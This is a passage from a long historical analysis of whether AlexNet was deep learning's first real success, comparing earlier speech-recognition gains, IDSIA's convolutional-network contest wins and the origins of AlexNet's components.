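| Broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

For Google Voice Input, the older system was trained on much more speech than the deep network. On YouTube videos, the deep network still got nearly half the words wrong. Switchboard is by far the most impressive case, which is presumably why people quote it. But deep networks beat the older systems on every task, at three different companies, and that is harder to attribute to luck than any single result.

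### Products before October 2012

On 14 June 2012 Microsoft announced that it was adding deep networks to its Audio Video Indexing Service, which makes recordings searchable. Knies (2012), in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, calls this the first deep-network speech recogniser in a commercial product. In tests it made 10% to 20% fewer errors than the best Gaussian-mixture systems and used about 30% less processing time. The reduction in errors was smaller than on Switchboard, perhaps because the best older systems adapted to each speaker and Seide's main baseline did not.

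Google followed on 6 August with *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, a post by Vincent Vanhoucke of its speech team. Vanhoucke (2012) wrote that people who spoke to a phone running the latest version of Android were probably talking to a neural network, which had reduced the error rate by over 20%. He dated the first demonstrations of the approach to the late 1980s and wrote that a "20-year dry-spell" had followed. For the early work, he cited a 1989 paper that Hinton co-authored.

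Entries for the 2012 ImageNet contest closed on 30 September. By then, one of the world's largest software companies was selling a deep-learning product and another had put one on its customers' phones. AlexNet can therefore be called the first real success of deep learning only if the claim is limited to computer vision.

### The Tianjin demonstration

Microsoft's best-known demonstration came thirteen days after the ImageNet workshop, slightly too late to count as a precursor. On 25 October 2012, the company's research chief, Rick Rashid, spoke in Tianjin, China, to about 2,000 people, mostly students. As he spoke, his English words appeared on a large screen above his head. Towards the end he paused after each sentence, and the audience heard it in Mandarin, a language he has never spoken, in an imitation of his voice. Markoff reported "stunned applause".

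In *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology*, Rashid describes a system that turned spoken English into spoken Chinese. A deep-network recogniser converted the speech into English text. A translation program then found Chinese equivalents for the words and put them into Chinese order. Finally, a speech synthesiser, built from a few hours of a native Chinese speaker's recordings and about an hour of Rashid's English, read the result aloud. By his account, the new recogniser got one word in seven or eight wrong, compared with one in four or five for earlier ones. He called this the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979.

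Rashid credits deep networks only with the recognition step. *Speech-to-speech translation*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, called the demonstration "less of a breakthrough than an evolutionary step", a new version of an old combination of three gradually improving technologies. Both descriptions seem fair, because the error rate had dropped sharply, but the demonstration that the students in Tianjin applauded also relied on decades of work on translation and synthetic voices.

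### Switchboard beside ImageNet

The relative error reduction makes it possible to put the two results side by side:

Switchboard, 2011: (27.4 − 18.5) / 27.4 = 32%

ImageNet, 2012: (26.2 − 16.4) / 26.2 = 37%

The second line uses AlexNet's error without extra training data and the runner-up's error. By this measure, the speech improvement was nearly as large as AlexNet's, and it came a year earlier. Averaging five networks lowered AlexNet's error. A single network's error of 18.2% would have been 31% lower than the runner-up's.

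The comparison favors the speech result in one respect, because Seide, Li and Yu built their own baseline, while AlexNet beat systems that rival teams had tuned as well as they could, on a secret test set. The speech baseline was strong, but older methods with more data could match the network. Nobody tested whether the older vision methods would also catch up if given six times as many photographs. A missed word and a missing label are also different kinds of error, so a gap of five percentage points between the two reductions means very little.

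### Whether speech results were evidence about vision

A defender of the 2012 story can accept these results but object that they were limited to speech. The networks in these systems only classified short, fixed-length stretches of sound, while the Markov model handled timing and the language model corrected many mistakes. Image recognition has no comparable aids, and an object may appear anywhere in a photograph, at any size. Most of the speech networks also weren't convolutional. According to Hsu, Toronto's students had their first successes in speech, but success with images would suggest that the method was general-purpose. He adds that even AlexNet didn't convince veteran vision researchers. Speech results would therefore have been unlikely to change their approach.

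The Switchboard and AlexNet results had a lot in common, although nobody could have calculated AlexNet's error rate from Switchboard. In both, a network with many layers, trained by backpropagation on graphics processors, overtook a method that relied on hand-designed features, and both had plenty of labelled data. Deng writes that by 2009 speech researchers, with government support going back to the 1980s, had collected more labelled data than any other discipline. If so, speech was a natural place for deep learning to work first, and a large labelled collection of photographs was an obvious place to try next.

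The Switchboard experiments also showed, before the contest, that the unsupervised first stage, which had looked essential in 2009, hardly mattered with enough labelled speech. AlexNet did without it altogether. On TIMIT, networks did better on a less processed form of the sound than on the standard hand-designed one, which hinted that they could do without some hand-designed processing.

Deng reports that in Microsoft's experiments, neural networks' relative advantage over Gaussian mixtures grew with the amount of data, from TIMIT to voice search to Switchboard, which hinted that scale mattered. The evidence is limited because the network's design also changed between experiments, and the pattern doesn't hold across companies. YouTube had far more training speech than Switchboard but a much smaller gain. Still, Hinton drew a practical lesson from the 2009 results. Understanding AI repeats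 an anecdote in which he told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one and was refused.

Someone who followed speech recognition in 2011 therefore had good reason to think deep networks were more likely to succeed with images, but not to expect a ten-point win the following autumn. The objection that speech isn't vision also doesn't support the broader claim that deep learning as a whole succeeded overnight, because an account of the whole field has to include speech.

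### From published results to belief in the field

A benchmark paper records what a system scored and when the score became public, but it is a poor guide to what its readers believed. People publish their successes far more often than their failures, and researchers who read a paper and remain unimpressed seldom write that down. Authors also tend to leave their own doubts out of the final text. The abstract of the Switchboard paper does not mention that Seide had expected a much smaller gain, or that, as he told Chang, people had "commonly assumed" that a neural network could not handle so many senones. Both details come from an interview given after the result was known, when low initial expectations made for a better story.

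What people spend time and money on is stronger evidence. Before the ImageNet result, a speaker at the Odyssey 2012 workshop called deep learning "the hot topic" and counted tens of papers on it in that year's Interspeech programme, according to a SuperLectures transcript. A speech journal had already given it a special section. Its guest editors included Yu, Hinton and Nelson Morgan, who had worked on the hybrid speech recognition systems of the 1990s. These are enthusiasts describing their own subject, but the conference papers, journal pages and products were real.

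Even after Google committed to neural networks, it adopted them unevenly. It put one on Android phones in the summer of 2012. Its Google Voice transcription service, launched in 2009, had relied on Gaussian mixtures, and in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*, Beaufays (2015) still described the service's improvements from neural networks as recent.

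## Image-recognition results before AlexNet

Convolutional networks from the Swiss lab IDSIA had won four image-analysis contests before entries for the 2012 ImageNet contest closed. Like AlexNet, they ran on graphics processors and learned by ordinary backpropagation. Because these wins were in vision, they are a more direct test than speech results of whether AlexNet was the first real success in computer vision.

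### How IDSIA trained its networks

Dan Cireşan, a postdoctoral researcher in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, built the networks with Ueli Meier, Jonathan Masci and others. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011), a technical report, describes the design. Convolutional layers alternate with pooling layers, and the program adjusts the weights after each image.

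Speed was the main advance. The program ran 10 to 60 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary one. For a very large network, one pass through the training images took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours, so the team could try designs that would otherwise have taken months to train.

The program also distorted the training images at random before each pass, so the network rarely trained on exactly the same picture twice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, shifting the images by up to 5% reduced the error from 28.9% to 20.3%. Tripling the number of filters in each layer then reduced it by less than one more percentage point.

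Many researchers still believed that a deep network needed an unsupervised first stage before it could learn from labels. Cireşan and colleagues skipped that stage and concluded that it was unnecessary given enough labelled images. Their networks set or equalled the record on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Images | Best earlier error | IDSIA, early 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORB | Toys in five categories, photographed in stereo | 2.87% | 2.53% |
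| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs in ten categories | 20.40% | 19.51% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.35% | 0.35% |

These gains were small. The lab itself had set the earlier MNIST record, using a network without convolutional layers. The NORB result depended on fixed contrast filters that the team had chosen by hand, although the report's abstract describes the feature extractors as "neither carefully designed nor pre-wired". Without those filters the error was 4.71%, much higher than the existing record. A vision researcher who read the report in early 2011 could reasonably have seen it as steady progress.

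### Averaging several networks

The larger improvements came a year later. In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported the results of averaging the output probabilities of several networks. Each network started from different random weights, and some trained on versions of the images with altered contrast or proportions, so their mistakes differed.

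On MNIST, 35 networks had an average error of 0.44%, but averaging their outputs cut the error to 0.23%, or 23 of the 10,000 test digits. People get roughly 0.2% wrong. A single network trained on all seven versions of the digits at once had an error of 0.52%, so the gain came from the averaging and not from the additional versions of the data.

The next table compares the 2012 networks with the best earlier results from other groups. The relative reductions are calculated from the error rates.

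| Task | Categories | Best of others | IDSIA, 2012 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 0.39% | 0.23% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 18.50% | 11.21% | 39% |
| NORB with cluttered backgrounds | 6 | 5.00% | 3.57% | 29% |
| Scanned Chinese characters | 3,755 | 10.01% | 6.5% | 35% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 1.69% | 0.54% | 68% |

The NORB result in the table comes from training on the same amount of data that earlier groups used. Training on five times as much data reduced the error to 2.70%.

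IDSIA's CIFAR-10 result is the closest precedent for AlexNet's, because it involved photographs of animals and vehicles. IDSIA achieved a relative error reduction of 39%, eight months before AlexNet achieved 37% on ImageNet. But the CIFAR-10 photographs were only 32 pixels wide and fell into ten categories instead of a thousand. Most of the gain also came from averaging eight networks, since their individual errors averaged 17.4%. IDSIA also ran its own test on public data, whereas the ImageNet organisers withheld the test labels.

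### The German traffic-sign contest

IDSIA's best-known win came in a contest that Johannes Stallkamp and three colleagues in Bochum and Copenhagen organised in 2011. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) describes how the organisers filmed about ten hours of daytime driving on German roads and cut out more than 50,000 images of signs in 43 classes. They kept 30 images of each physical sign, from small and distant to close and often blurred. All the images of one sign went into the same part of the dataset, so no program could score by recognising a sign it had seen in training. Half of the images were for training, and the other half formed two test sets.

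The first phase took place online and attracted more than 20 teams. They had the training images for seven weeks and then three days to label the first test set. Because the website showed scores immediately and at first didn't limit entries, a few teams submitted many slight variations, in effect tuning their programs to the test. The organisers then capped entries at ten per team. A dishonest team could also have labelled images by hand in three days, so the organisers planned a second phase with unseen images, held live at a neural-network conference in San Jose, California, that August.

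IDSIA won the online phase by one or two images. It classified 98.98% of the images correctly, against 98.97% for Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun of New York University. IDSIA's entry still relied partly on hand-designed features, because it averaged a convolutional network with a simpler network that used precomputed descriptions of the edges in each image. The best entry without a neural network, a support vector machine from a group in Leuven, scored 97.88%, making about twice as many mistakes as IDSIA's.

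For the final, IDSIA dropped the hand-designed features and used 25 convolutional networks, five for the original images and five for each of four contrast adjustments. Training them took 37 hours on four graphics processors. The organisers published the results in *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012). The error counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Entrant | Correct | Mistakes in 12,630 images |
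|---|---|---|
| IDSIA: 25 convolutional networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best human | 99.22% | about 99 |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% | about 147 |
| Sermanet and LeCun: convolutional network | 98.31% | about 213 |
| Paris team CAOR: random forest on hand-designed features | 96.14% | about 488 |
| Organisers' baseline: simple linear method on hand-designed features | 95.68% | about 546 |

The two human scores come from separate experiments. In one, 32 people each classified 400 randomly chosen images. In the other, eight people classified 500 images, and the best of them then classified the entire test set over several sessions. IDSIA's lead over that person was statistically significant but modest. If the two had been equally accurate, a gap this large would have occurred by chance about once in seventy tries.

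The person and the networks also made different mistakes. More than 70% of the person's errors were on speed-limit signs, where the digits were hard to read at low resolution. The networks had trouble with some signs that people found easy. More than 15% of IDSIA's errors came from a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, which was so overexposed in half of its images that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. The person was more accurate on warning signs and on signs with a unique shape, such as the stop sign.

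Schmidhuber calls the result "superhuman", which is true of this test. But Stallkamp and colleagues point out that the people were doing an unfamiliar task that did not resemble real traffic. The images were already cropped around the signs, so finding them was not part of the test. Road signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, which may be why even the simple linear method got more than 95% right.

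### Why the traffic-sign figures differ

Accounts of the final give IDSIA's error as either 0.56% or 0.54%. *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution* (Schmidhuber, 2021) gives 0.56% in a caption about the on-site session. The organisers published an accuracy of 99.46%, equivalent to an error of 0.54%, which newspapers repeated and IDSIA's 2012 paper also reports. On 12,630 images, the two error rates amount to 71 and 68 mistakes. A difference of three images could easily arise between a provisional count and a final one, though no account explains the change. 0.54% is the better figure to cite because it comes from the organisers' full report.

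Human error rates vary more, because there were two phases and two kinds of experiment. In the final, the average person got 1.16% wrong and the best person 0.78%. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) gives 1.19%, which seems to be the average from the online phase, when test subjects received 36 other sets of images. The claim that the networks made half as many mistakes as people holds for the average person, but the best person made only about 1.5 times as many as IDSIA.

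The organisers' report on the online phase lists human accuracy as 99.81%, well above every program. That must be a misprint for 98.81%, which matches Schmidhuber's 1.19% error rate and the human score's place in the table, below 98.97%. The report's detailed results also rule out 99.81%. People got 97.39% of the speed-limit signs right, and about a third of all the images showed such signs, so even a perfect score on the rest would give only about 99.1%.

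Markoff made two more errors in the New York Times. He wrote that the test had 50,000 images, which is roughly the size of the whole collection. He also described the 99.22% as the top score among the 32 participants, though it came from the separate experiment.

### Handwriting and medical images

IDSIA's other contest wins include:

- **Connected handwriting, 2009.** Three contests, in Arabic, Farsi and French. The lab used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward from earlier steps.
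- **Chinese handwriting, May 2011.** The first of the four wins with convolutional networks, at a conference on document analysis.
- **Cell membranes, spring 2012.** The task was to trace the membranes between nerve cells in electron-microscope images.
- **Mitosis detection, September 2012.** The program had to find dividing cells in large microscope images of breast-cancer tissue.

The traffic-sign win of August 2011 falls between the Chinese handwriting and cell-membrane contests. The dates of the convolutional wins come from Schmidhuber's own pages, which don't fully agree. His 2021 article puts the membrane contest in March 2012 in one place and in May in another, while *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, also from his website, gives March. One date may be a deadline and the other a conference, but both are before the 2012 ImageNet contest.

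He also writes that the networks won every contest they entered in 2011 and 2012. A list of wins cannot establish that, because it would leave out any losses. Other teams won the ImageNet contest in both years, so if he is right, IDSIA did not enter it in either year, and it is unknown how its networks would have done there in 2011.

The membrane and mitosis contests are relevant to the objection that IDSIA worked only on neatly cropped pictures, because the program must find the objects in a large microscope image as well as name them. The objection that IDSIA's datasets were small does not apply to its work on Chinese characters. Cireşan and colleagues trained on 938,679 images in 3,755 categories, compared with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories for ImageNet. They estimated that training on that scale without graphics processors would have taken more than a year. But the characters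 were black strokes on a plain background, in images 48 pixels square, while AlexNet's inputs were in colour and 224 pixels square.

### The Google and Stanford network

Another group, from Google and Stanford, was working on a far larger part of ImageNet than the contest used. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, first released in December 2011, describes a very large network that assigned photographs to about 22,000 categories. The paper drew press attention the following summer. Markoff reported that the network was 15.8% accurate and did 70% better than the best earlier system.

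The 15.8% accuracy can't be compared directly with AlexNet's, because it counts only the network's single best guess, whereas the ImageNet contest allowed five. It was also measured over so many categories that random guessing would be right less than 0.005% of the time. The 70% relative gain in accuracy implies that the best earlier accuracy was about 9.3%, so the error rate fell from about 90.7% to 84.2%. Because most answers were still wrong, that was a relative reduction in error of only 7%.

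The group began with the unsupervised training that IDSIA had left out, using unlabelled pictures from YouTube and ImageNet. As a control, it also trained the network from random weights using only labelled pictures.

| ImageNet version | With unsupervised stage | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: 9 million images, about 10,000 categories | 19.2% correct | 16.1% correct |
| 2011: 14 million images, about 22,000 categories | 15.8% correct | 13.6% correct |

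On the smaller version, the full method was 15% better than the best published result, which implies that the earlier result was about 16.7%. The network trained only on labels fell slightly short of that earlier result. AlexNet soon won without an unsupervised stage, although the evidence in mid-2012 could reasonably have suggested that one was essential for large collections of photographs. The Google and Stanford result shows that researchers were already testing large neural networks on ImageNet before the contest, and that these networks could beat other methods on it, though not by a margin like AlexNet's.

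### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber has argued for years that IDSIA's wins started the deep-learning revolution in computer vision and that others have given them too little credit. In his 2021 article he calls the networks "DanNet", after Cireşan, though the lab's papers from 2011 and early 2012 do not use that name. He writes that DanNet "triggers" the revolution and that the "similar AlexNet joined the party" in December 2012, when the AlexNet paper appeared, two months after the contest result.

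*Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* calls LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's sentence about the neglect of convolutional networks before 2012 misleading, because a neural network had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest. The criticism has some merit, particularly as LeCun's own team had come second among the programs in the final. But the sentence is about what the mainstream paid attention to, and the mainstream may not have noticed a contest held at a neural-network conference.

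*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* cites the work of Cireşan's team at IDSIA. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton compare the way they split their network across two graphics processors with the team's "columnar" networks. They also mention the team's near-human MNIST score as an example of what is possible on simple tasks with small datasets, and argue that recognising realistic objects takes far more training images because the objects vary so much. In SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021), Schmidhuber himself describes AlexNet as "citing DanNet". His remaining complaint about the paper's citations concerns older work by other people, which he says was the source of several parts of AlexNet.

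Whether IDSIA influenced AlexNet is harder to settle. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), Schmidhuber writes that groups at Toronto, Stanford and Google "adopted" his lab's method. The Toronto team's citations prove that they knew about the method by the time they wrote their paper, but not that they got the idea from it. Krizhevsky already had his own software for convolutional networks. Two labs that knew the same older literature and bought the same graphics cards could have arrived at similar designs independently.

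Defenders of AlexNet's special status reply that the ImageNet contest was a much harder test. Commenters on the discussion site Hacker News had an early version of this argument after the 2012 results came out. One called ImageNet "by far the hardest vision contest" and nearly two orders of magnitude larger than the others. Another dismissed it as "only one local contest", and a third pointed out that only seven teams had taken part.

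The claim that ImageNet was far larger than earlier datasets is exaggerated. It had about 33 times as many training images as the traffic-sign final and 26 times as many as CIFAR-10, but only about 1.4 times as many as the Chinese character collection. There is a stronger case that ImageNet was harder. Every German stop sign has the same design, whereas two strawberries or two terriers can look quite different, and ImageNet's objects might appear at any size and among other objects. The best programs of 2011 missed a quarter of ImageNet's images even with five guesses per image, while a simple linear method identified more than 95% of the traffic signs with one guess.

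The traffic-sign test also left little room for improvement. On the organisers' permanent leaderboard, *GTSRB Results* (Institut für Neuroinformatik), the best later entry reaches 99.71%, a quarter of a point above IDSIA's 2011 score. AlexNet still misclassified about 16% of ImageNet's images, so rivals could copy it, improve it and see the gain in their scores.

Vision researchers may have cared most about where the evidence came from. Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher, wanted to see neural networks tested on realistic photographs. IDSIA first announced its results outside the vision field, presenting its traffic-sign networks at a neural-network conference and its early benchmark records at a general AI conference, in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*. Cireşan and colleagues brought the averaged networks to CVPR, the leading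 computer vision conference, in June 2012, just over three months before entries closed for that year's ImageNet contest. ImageNet was a contest for vision researchers, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that more than fifty institutions had taken part by 2014.

### What remains of the 2012 story

The traffic-sign final makes it very hard to defend the claim that AlexNet was deep learning's first real success in vision, which the speech-recognition results had left open. The final was an open contest with unseen test images, independent organisers and a practical purpose, and convolutional networks took the top two places among the programs. The claim holds only if "real" means success on a large and varied collection of everyday photographs. That is a reasonable standard, but most retellings never state it.

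Convolutional networks had been winning contests for over a year before AlexNet, and the Google and Stanford group had already tried a large network on ImageNet itself, so deep learning's rise did not begin with one contest. Researchers had not abandoned neural networks either. In January 2011, Cireşan and colleagues wrote that deep layered models were "by community consensus" among the most promising for recognising objects. That was a generous description of their own field, and in the same report they complained of a "common belief" that backpropagation could not train deep networks. Each remark was probably true of a different group of researchers.

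These earlier results don't show that people expected AlexNet to win by as much as it did. IDSIA's records made a good result at ImageNet more likely, but going from ten categories of tiny photographs to a thousand categories of full-sized ones was a big step, and a careful observer could have doubted that the method would still work.

IDSIA's wins do not weaken the claim that the field converted quickly after the 2012 ImageNet contest, and arguably strengthen it. They did not cause most vision researchers to switch to deep convolutional networks in 2011, whereas most entrants in the 2013 ImageNet contest used them. That wide adoption followed AlexNet is also the main difficulty for Schmidhuber's claim that his lab triggered the revolution. Vision researchers may still have been about to switch anyway. IDSIA's paper had been in front of them for less than four months when the ImageNet results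 came out, too short a time to tell whether it would have persuaded them without AlexNet.

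## Where the parts of the winning network came from

AlexNet and the IDSIA networks resembled each other because both teams used the same older parts. Nearly every component of AlexNet had appeared in print by 2010, and two date from around 1970. The main exception is dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in 2012.

Most of the dates in the table come from Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*. He has a stake in disputes over credit, but these attributions mostly concern people outside his lab.

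| Part | What it does | Earlier history | What AlexNet changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Applies the same filters across the image | Fukushima, 1979; trained by backpropagation from 1989 | Many more filters, on larger colour images |
| Max-pooling | Keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood | Weng and colleagues, 1992; combined with backpropagation in 2007 | Let the neighbourhoods overlap |
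| Backpropagation | Works out how each weight affects the loss | Linnainmaa, 1970; applied to neural networks in 1981; popular from 1986 | Nothing essential |
| Rectified linear units | Pass positive totals on and turn negative ones into zero | Fukushima, 1969; revived from 2009 | Used them throughout a large convolutional network |
| Data augmentation | Makes altered copies of the training images | Baird, 1990 | Random crops, mirror images and colour changes |
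| Dropout | Switches off random neurons during training | Hinton's group, 2012 | Applied it to the two largest layers |
| GPU training | Does the arithmetic in parallel | From about 2004; convolutional networks from 2006 | Split one network across two cards |

### Convolution, pooling and backpropagation

The layout of a convolutional network comes from biology. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. The cells they called simple need the edge to be in a particular place, while complex cells tolerate a shift. Kunihiko Fukushima imitated this arrangement in his Neocognitron of 1979, which alternates layers of filters with layers that shrink the resulting maps. He set some weights by hand and adjusted others with local rules that used no labels, instead of training the network by backpropagation.

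Backpropagation developed separately. Seppo Linnainmaa described it in a master's thesis in 1970 without mentioning neural networks, and Paul Werbos applied it to them in 1981. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version that made it popular. Jitendra Malik, introducing the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper in Communications of the ACM, writes that this version had far more impact because it coincided with a wider interest in how networks might represent knowledge.

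Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs combined the two lines of work in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. According to the abstract of *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), one network learned the whole task, from the image of a digit to its classification. LeCun, Boser and colleagues still built in their assumptions about images, but through the pattern of connections instead of hand-made features. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, they call the network's layout "highly constrained and specifically designed for the task".

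By 1998 the group had a larger version, LeNet-5, with seven layers and about 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights, and Understanding AI describes it as "simply far larger", with few differences in architecture. One difference was in pooling, where LeNet-5 averaged the values in each neighbourhood and AlexNet kept the largest.

Most of AlexNet's additional weights are in its fully connected layers. The last convolutional layer passes on 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers, and each of the 4,096 neurons in the next layer has a weight for every one of them. That layer alone has almost 38 million weights, compared with about 2.3 million in all five convolutional layers together.

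### Rectified linear units

LeNet-5's neurons used a scaled version of the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out for large positive and negative totals. That causes trouble for backpropagation, which multiplies the slopes of successive layers together. The slope of tanh is

1 − tanh²(x)

At x = 2, the slope of tanh is about 0.07. If a signal passes back through three neurons in that state, the slopes alone shrink it to 0.07³, or about 0.0003, of its original size, and the early layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, analysed this problem, now known as the vanishing gradient, in a 1991 thesis.

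A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 whenever its total input is positive, so it doesn't shrink the signal, and it takes little computation. Fukushima used the function in a model of vision in 1969, but researchers training networks by backpropagation mostly kept to S-shaped curves until about 2010, when LeCun's, Hinton's and Bengio's groups revived the rectified linear function.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton compared the two functions on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A four-layer network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh. The comparison was fair because they chose the best learning rate for each version separately. However, it measured only speed and does not show that rectified units would have given a lower final error with longer training.

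### Augmentation and dropout

A network with 60 million weights can easily memorise 1.2 million photographs. The team therefore trained on random 224 by 224 pixel crops of each 256 by 256 image, half of them mirrored. Each photograph could yield 2,048 crops, although most were nearly identical. A second procedure changed the colours slightly to imitate changes in lighting. The CPU prepared the next crops while the graphics cards were training, so the extra images added almost no training time.

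The idea of adding distorted images to training data was more than twenty years old when the winning network used it in 2012. In 1998, LeCun's group had cut LeNet-5's error from 0.95% to 0.8% by adding distorted digits to its training data.

Dropout was new, although it belongs to an older family of methods that add noise during training. The team applied it to the first two fully connected layers, which hold about nine-tenths of the weights, and switched off each neuron with probability one half. This roughly doubled the number of training steps the network needed.

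### Graphics processors

Researchers had tried to speed up neural networks with special chips long before they used graphics cards. Thomas Haigh's history in *Communications of the ACM* mentions such chips at Bell Labs. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard wrote in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) that such hardware "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". Graphics cards avoided much of this because video game players were already paying for their development.

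Graphics cards brought modest gains at first. Steinkraus and colleagues used one to train a two-layer network a little over three times faster than on an ordinary processor, and the first convolutional network on a graphics card, in 2006, was at most four times faster. Another group had reported a factor of 20 for a simpler network in 2004. Nvidia then released CUDA, a system that let programmers use its cards for general computing. In December 2009, Scherer and Behnke adapted convolutional networks to CUDA in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*. They explained that ordinary processors were too slow for large sets of high-resolution images, the same obstacle AlexNet had to overcome on ImageNet three years later.

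Krizhevsky's two cards had only three gigabytes of memory each, too little for the whole network, so each held half of it, and they exchanged results only at certain layers. Understanding AI puts the speed-up from the cards at "hundreds of times", which seems high, since IDSIA had measured factors of 10 to 60. If each card was 50 times faster than an ordinary processor, training AlexNet on one of those processors would have taken about a year and a half instead of five or six days, which would have made it very hard to test one design after another.

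### The team's own tests

The AlexNet paper reports how much several of these choices helped. The figures below are reductions in error, in percentage points.

| Choice | Single best guess | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards, compared with a one-card network with half as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
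| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Colour changes in the training images | over 1 | not given |

Response normalisation scales down a neuron's output when other filters respond strongly at the same place in the image. The team also tested it on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the error from 13% to 11%.

Adding the four top-5 gains from these refinements back to the single network's error of 18.2% gives 22.2%, still four points below the runner-up's 26.2%. The sum is rough because the gains may overlap, but it suggests that a plainer version would also have come first. Much of the advantage must have come from the basic design and from whatever allowed the network to be so large. The paper gives no error rate for a network without cropping or without dropout, and reports only "substantial overfitting" in each case.

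Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the error rate of the network's best guess by about two percentage points, even though, by the paper's count, each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the weights. Krizhevsky and his co-authors concluded that depth was important. The test supports that conclusion for their network, but such tests remove one part from a system whose other parts were tuned to work with it. A team that had never had that part might have found a substitute. Researchers later did so for dropout, which Malik described in 2017 as "not so crucial any more" because they had developed other ways to keep large networks under control.

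### The 1989 digit recogniser, re-run in 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and trained it with newer methods. His blog post became a teaching exercise, *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), from Chameleon, a computing testbed for researchers. The exercise describes the 1989 paper as possibly the earliest real-world use of a network trained end to end by backpropagation.

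The network had about 1,000 neurons and 9,760 weights. LeCun's group trained it on 7,291 images of digits, each 16 pixels square, and tested it on 2,007 others. The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy reproduced the work with digits from the later MNIST collection, shrunk to the same size. He also had to guess at details the paper left out, such as a wiring scheme between two layers. His training run took 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster than the original, which took three days on a workstation.

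The 1989 paper reports a test error of 5.0%, or 102 mistakes. Karpathy's copy made 82. He then made changes to the training one at a time, keeping each as he added the next.

| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| Modern loss function for classification | 87 |
| Modern method of adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 72 |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel, longer training | 43 |
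| Dropout and rectified linear units, longer training | 32 |

The new methods removed about 60% of the mistakes without making the trained network slower to use. Training took nearly four times as long and would have needed almost 12 days in 1989. Keeping the 1989 methods but training longer, on 50,000 digits instead of 7,291, cut mistakes from 82 to 54. Combining the larger dataset with the new methods left 24 mistakes.

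The biggest single improvement came from shifting the images. Karpathy wondered whether that idea was newer than the 1989 paper. It was, but by only a year if Schmidhuber's survey is right to credit it to Baird in 1990. AdamW, however, is newer than AlexNet.

The first two changes are too small to rank with confidence. If Karpathy had drawn a different sample of 2,007 digits, a count of about 80 mistakes could easily have been nine higher or lower. He also seems to have judged each change by its effect on the same test digits, which tends to make the final figure slightly better than it would be on new digits. His digits also came from a different collection, so his 82 mistakes don't mean that he improved on the original 102.

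The re-run is good evidence that the 1989 layout could do much more than its inventors got out of it, but much weaker evidence about what they could have discovered at the time. Karpathy already knew which ideas had survived 33 years of trial and error, and he could test each one within minutes. At three days per run, a researcher with one workstation in 1989 could have tried about 120 variations in a year, or about 30 with the longer training. The re-run also can't show how well the network would have worked on photographs. Digits are easy enough that a tiny network gets 95% of them right, and Karpathy points out that several later inventions help only in much larger networks.

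### Old parts and a new combination

On one reading, AlexNet contained very little that was new. Malik calls the AlexNet paper the most impactful in its field in five years, but also writes that the main features of the architecture had stayed the same since the 1980s. Schmidhuber similarly writes that his own lab's convolutional networks on graphics cards were "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense", but a commercially important advance in efficient programming.

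The other reading is that the combination was itself the invention. A reader's comment below the article in Understanding AI argues this, citing the economist Brian Arthur's view that every new technology combines existing ones, which were once new combinations of still older ones. The commenter adds that the sceptics were right, because AlexNet's components had not worked until they were combined.

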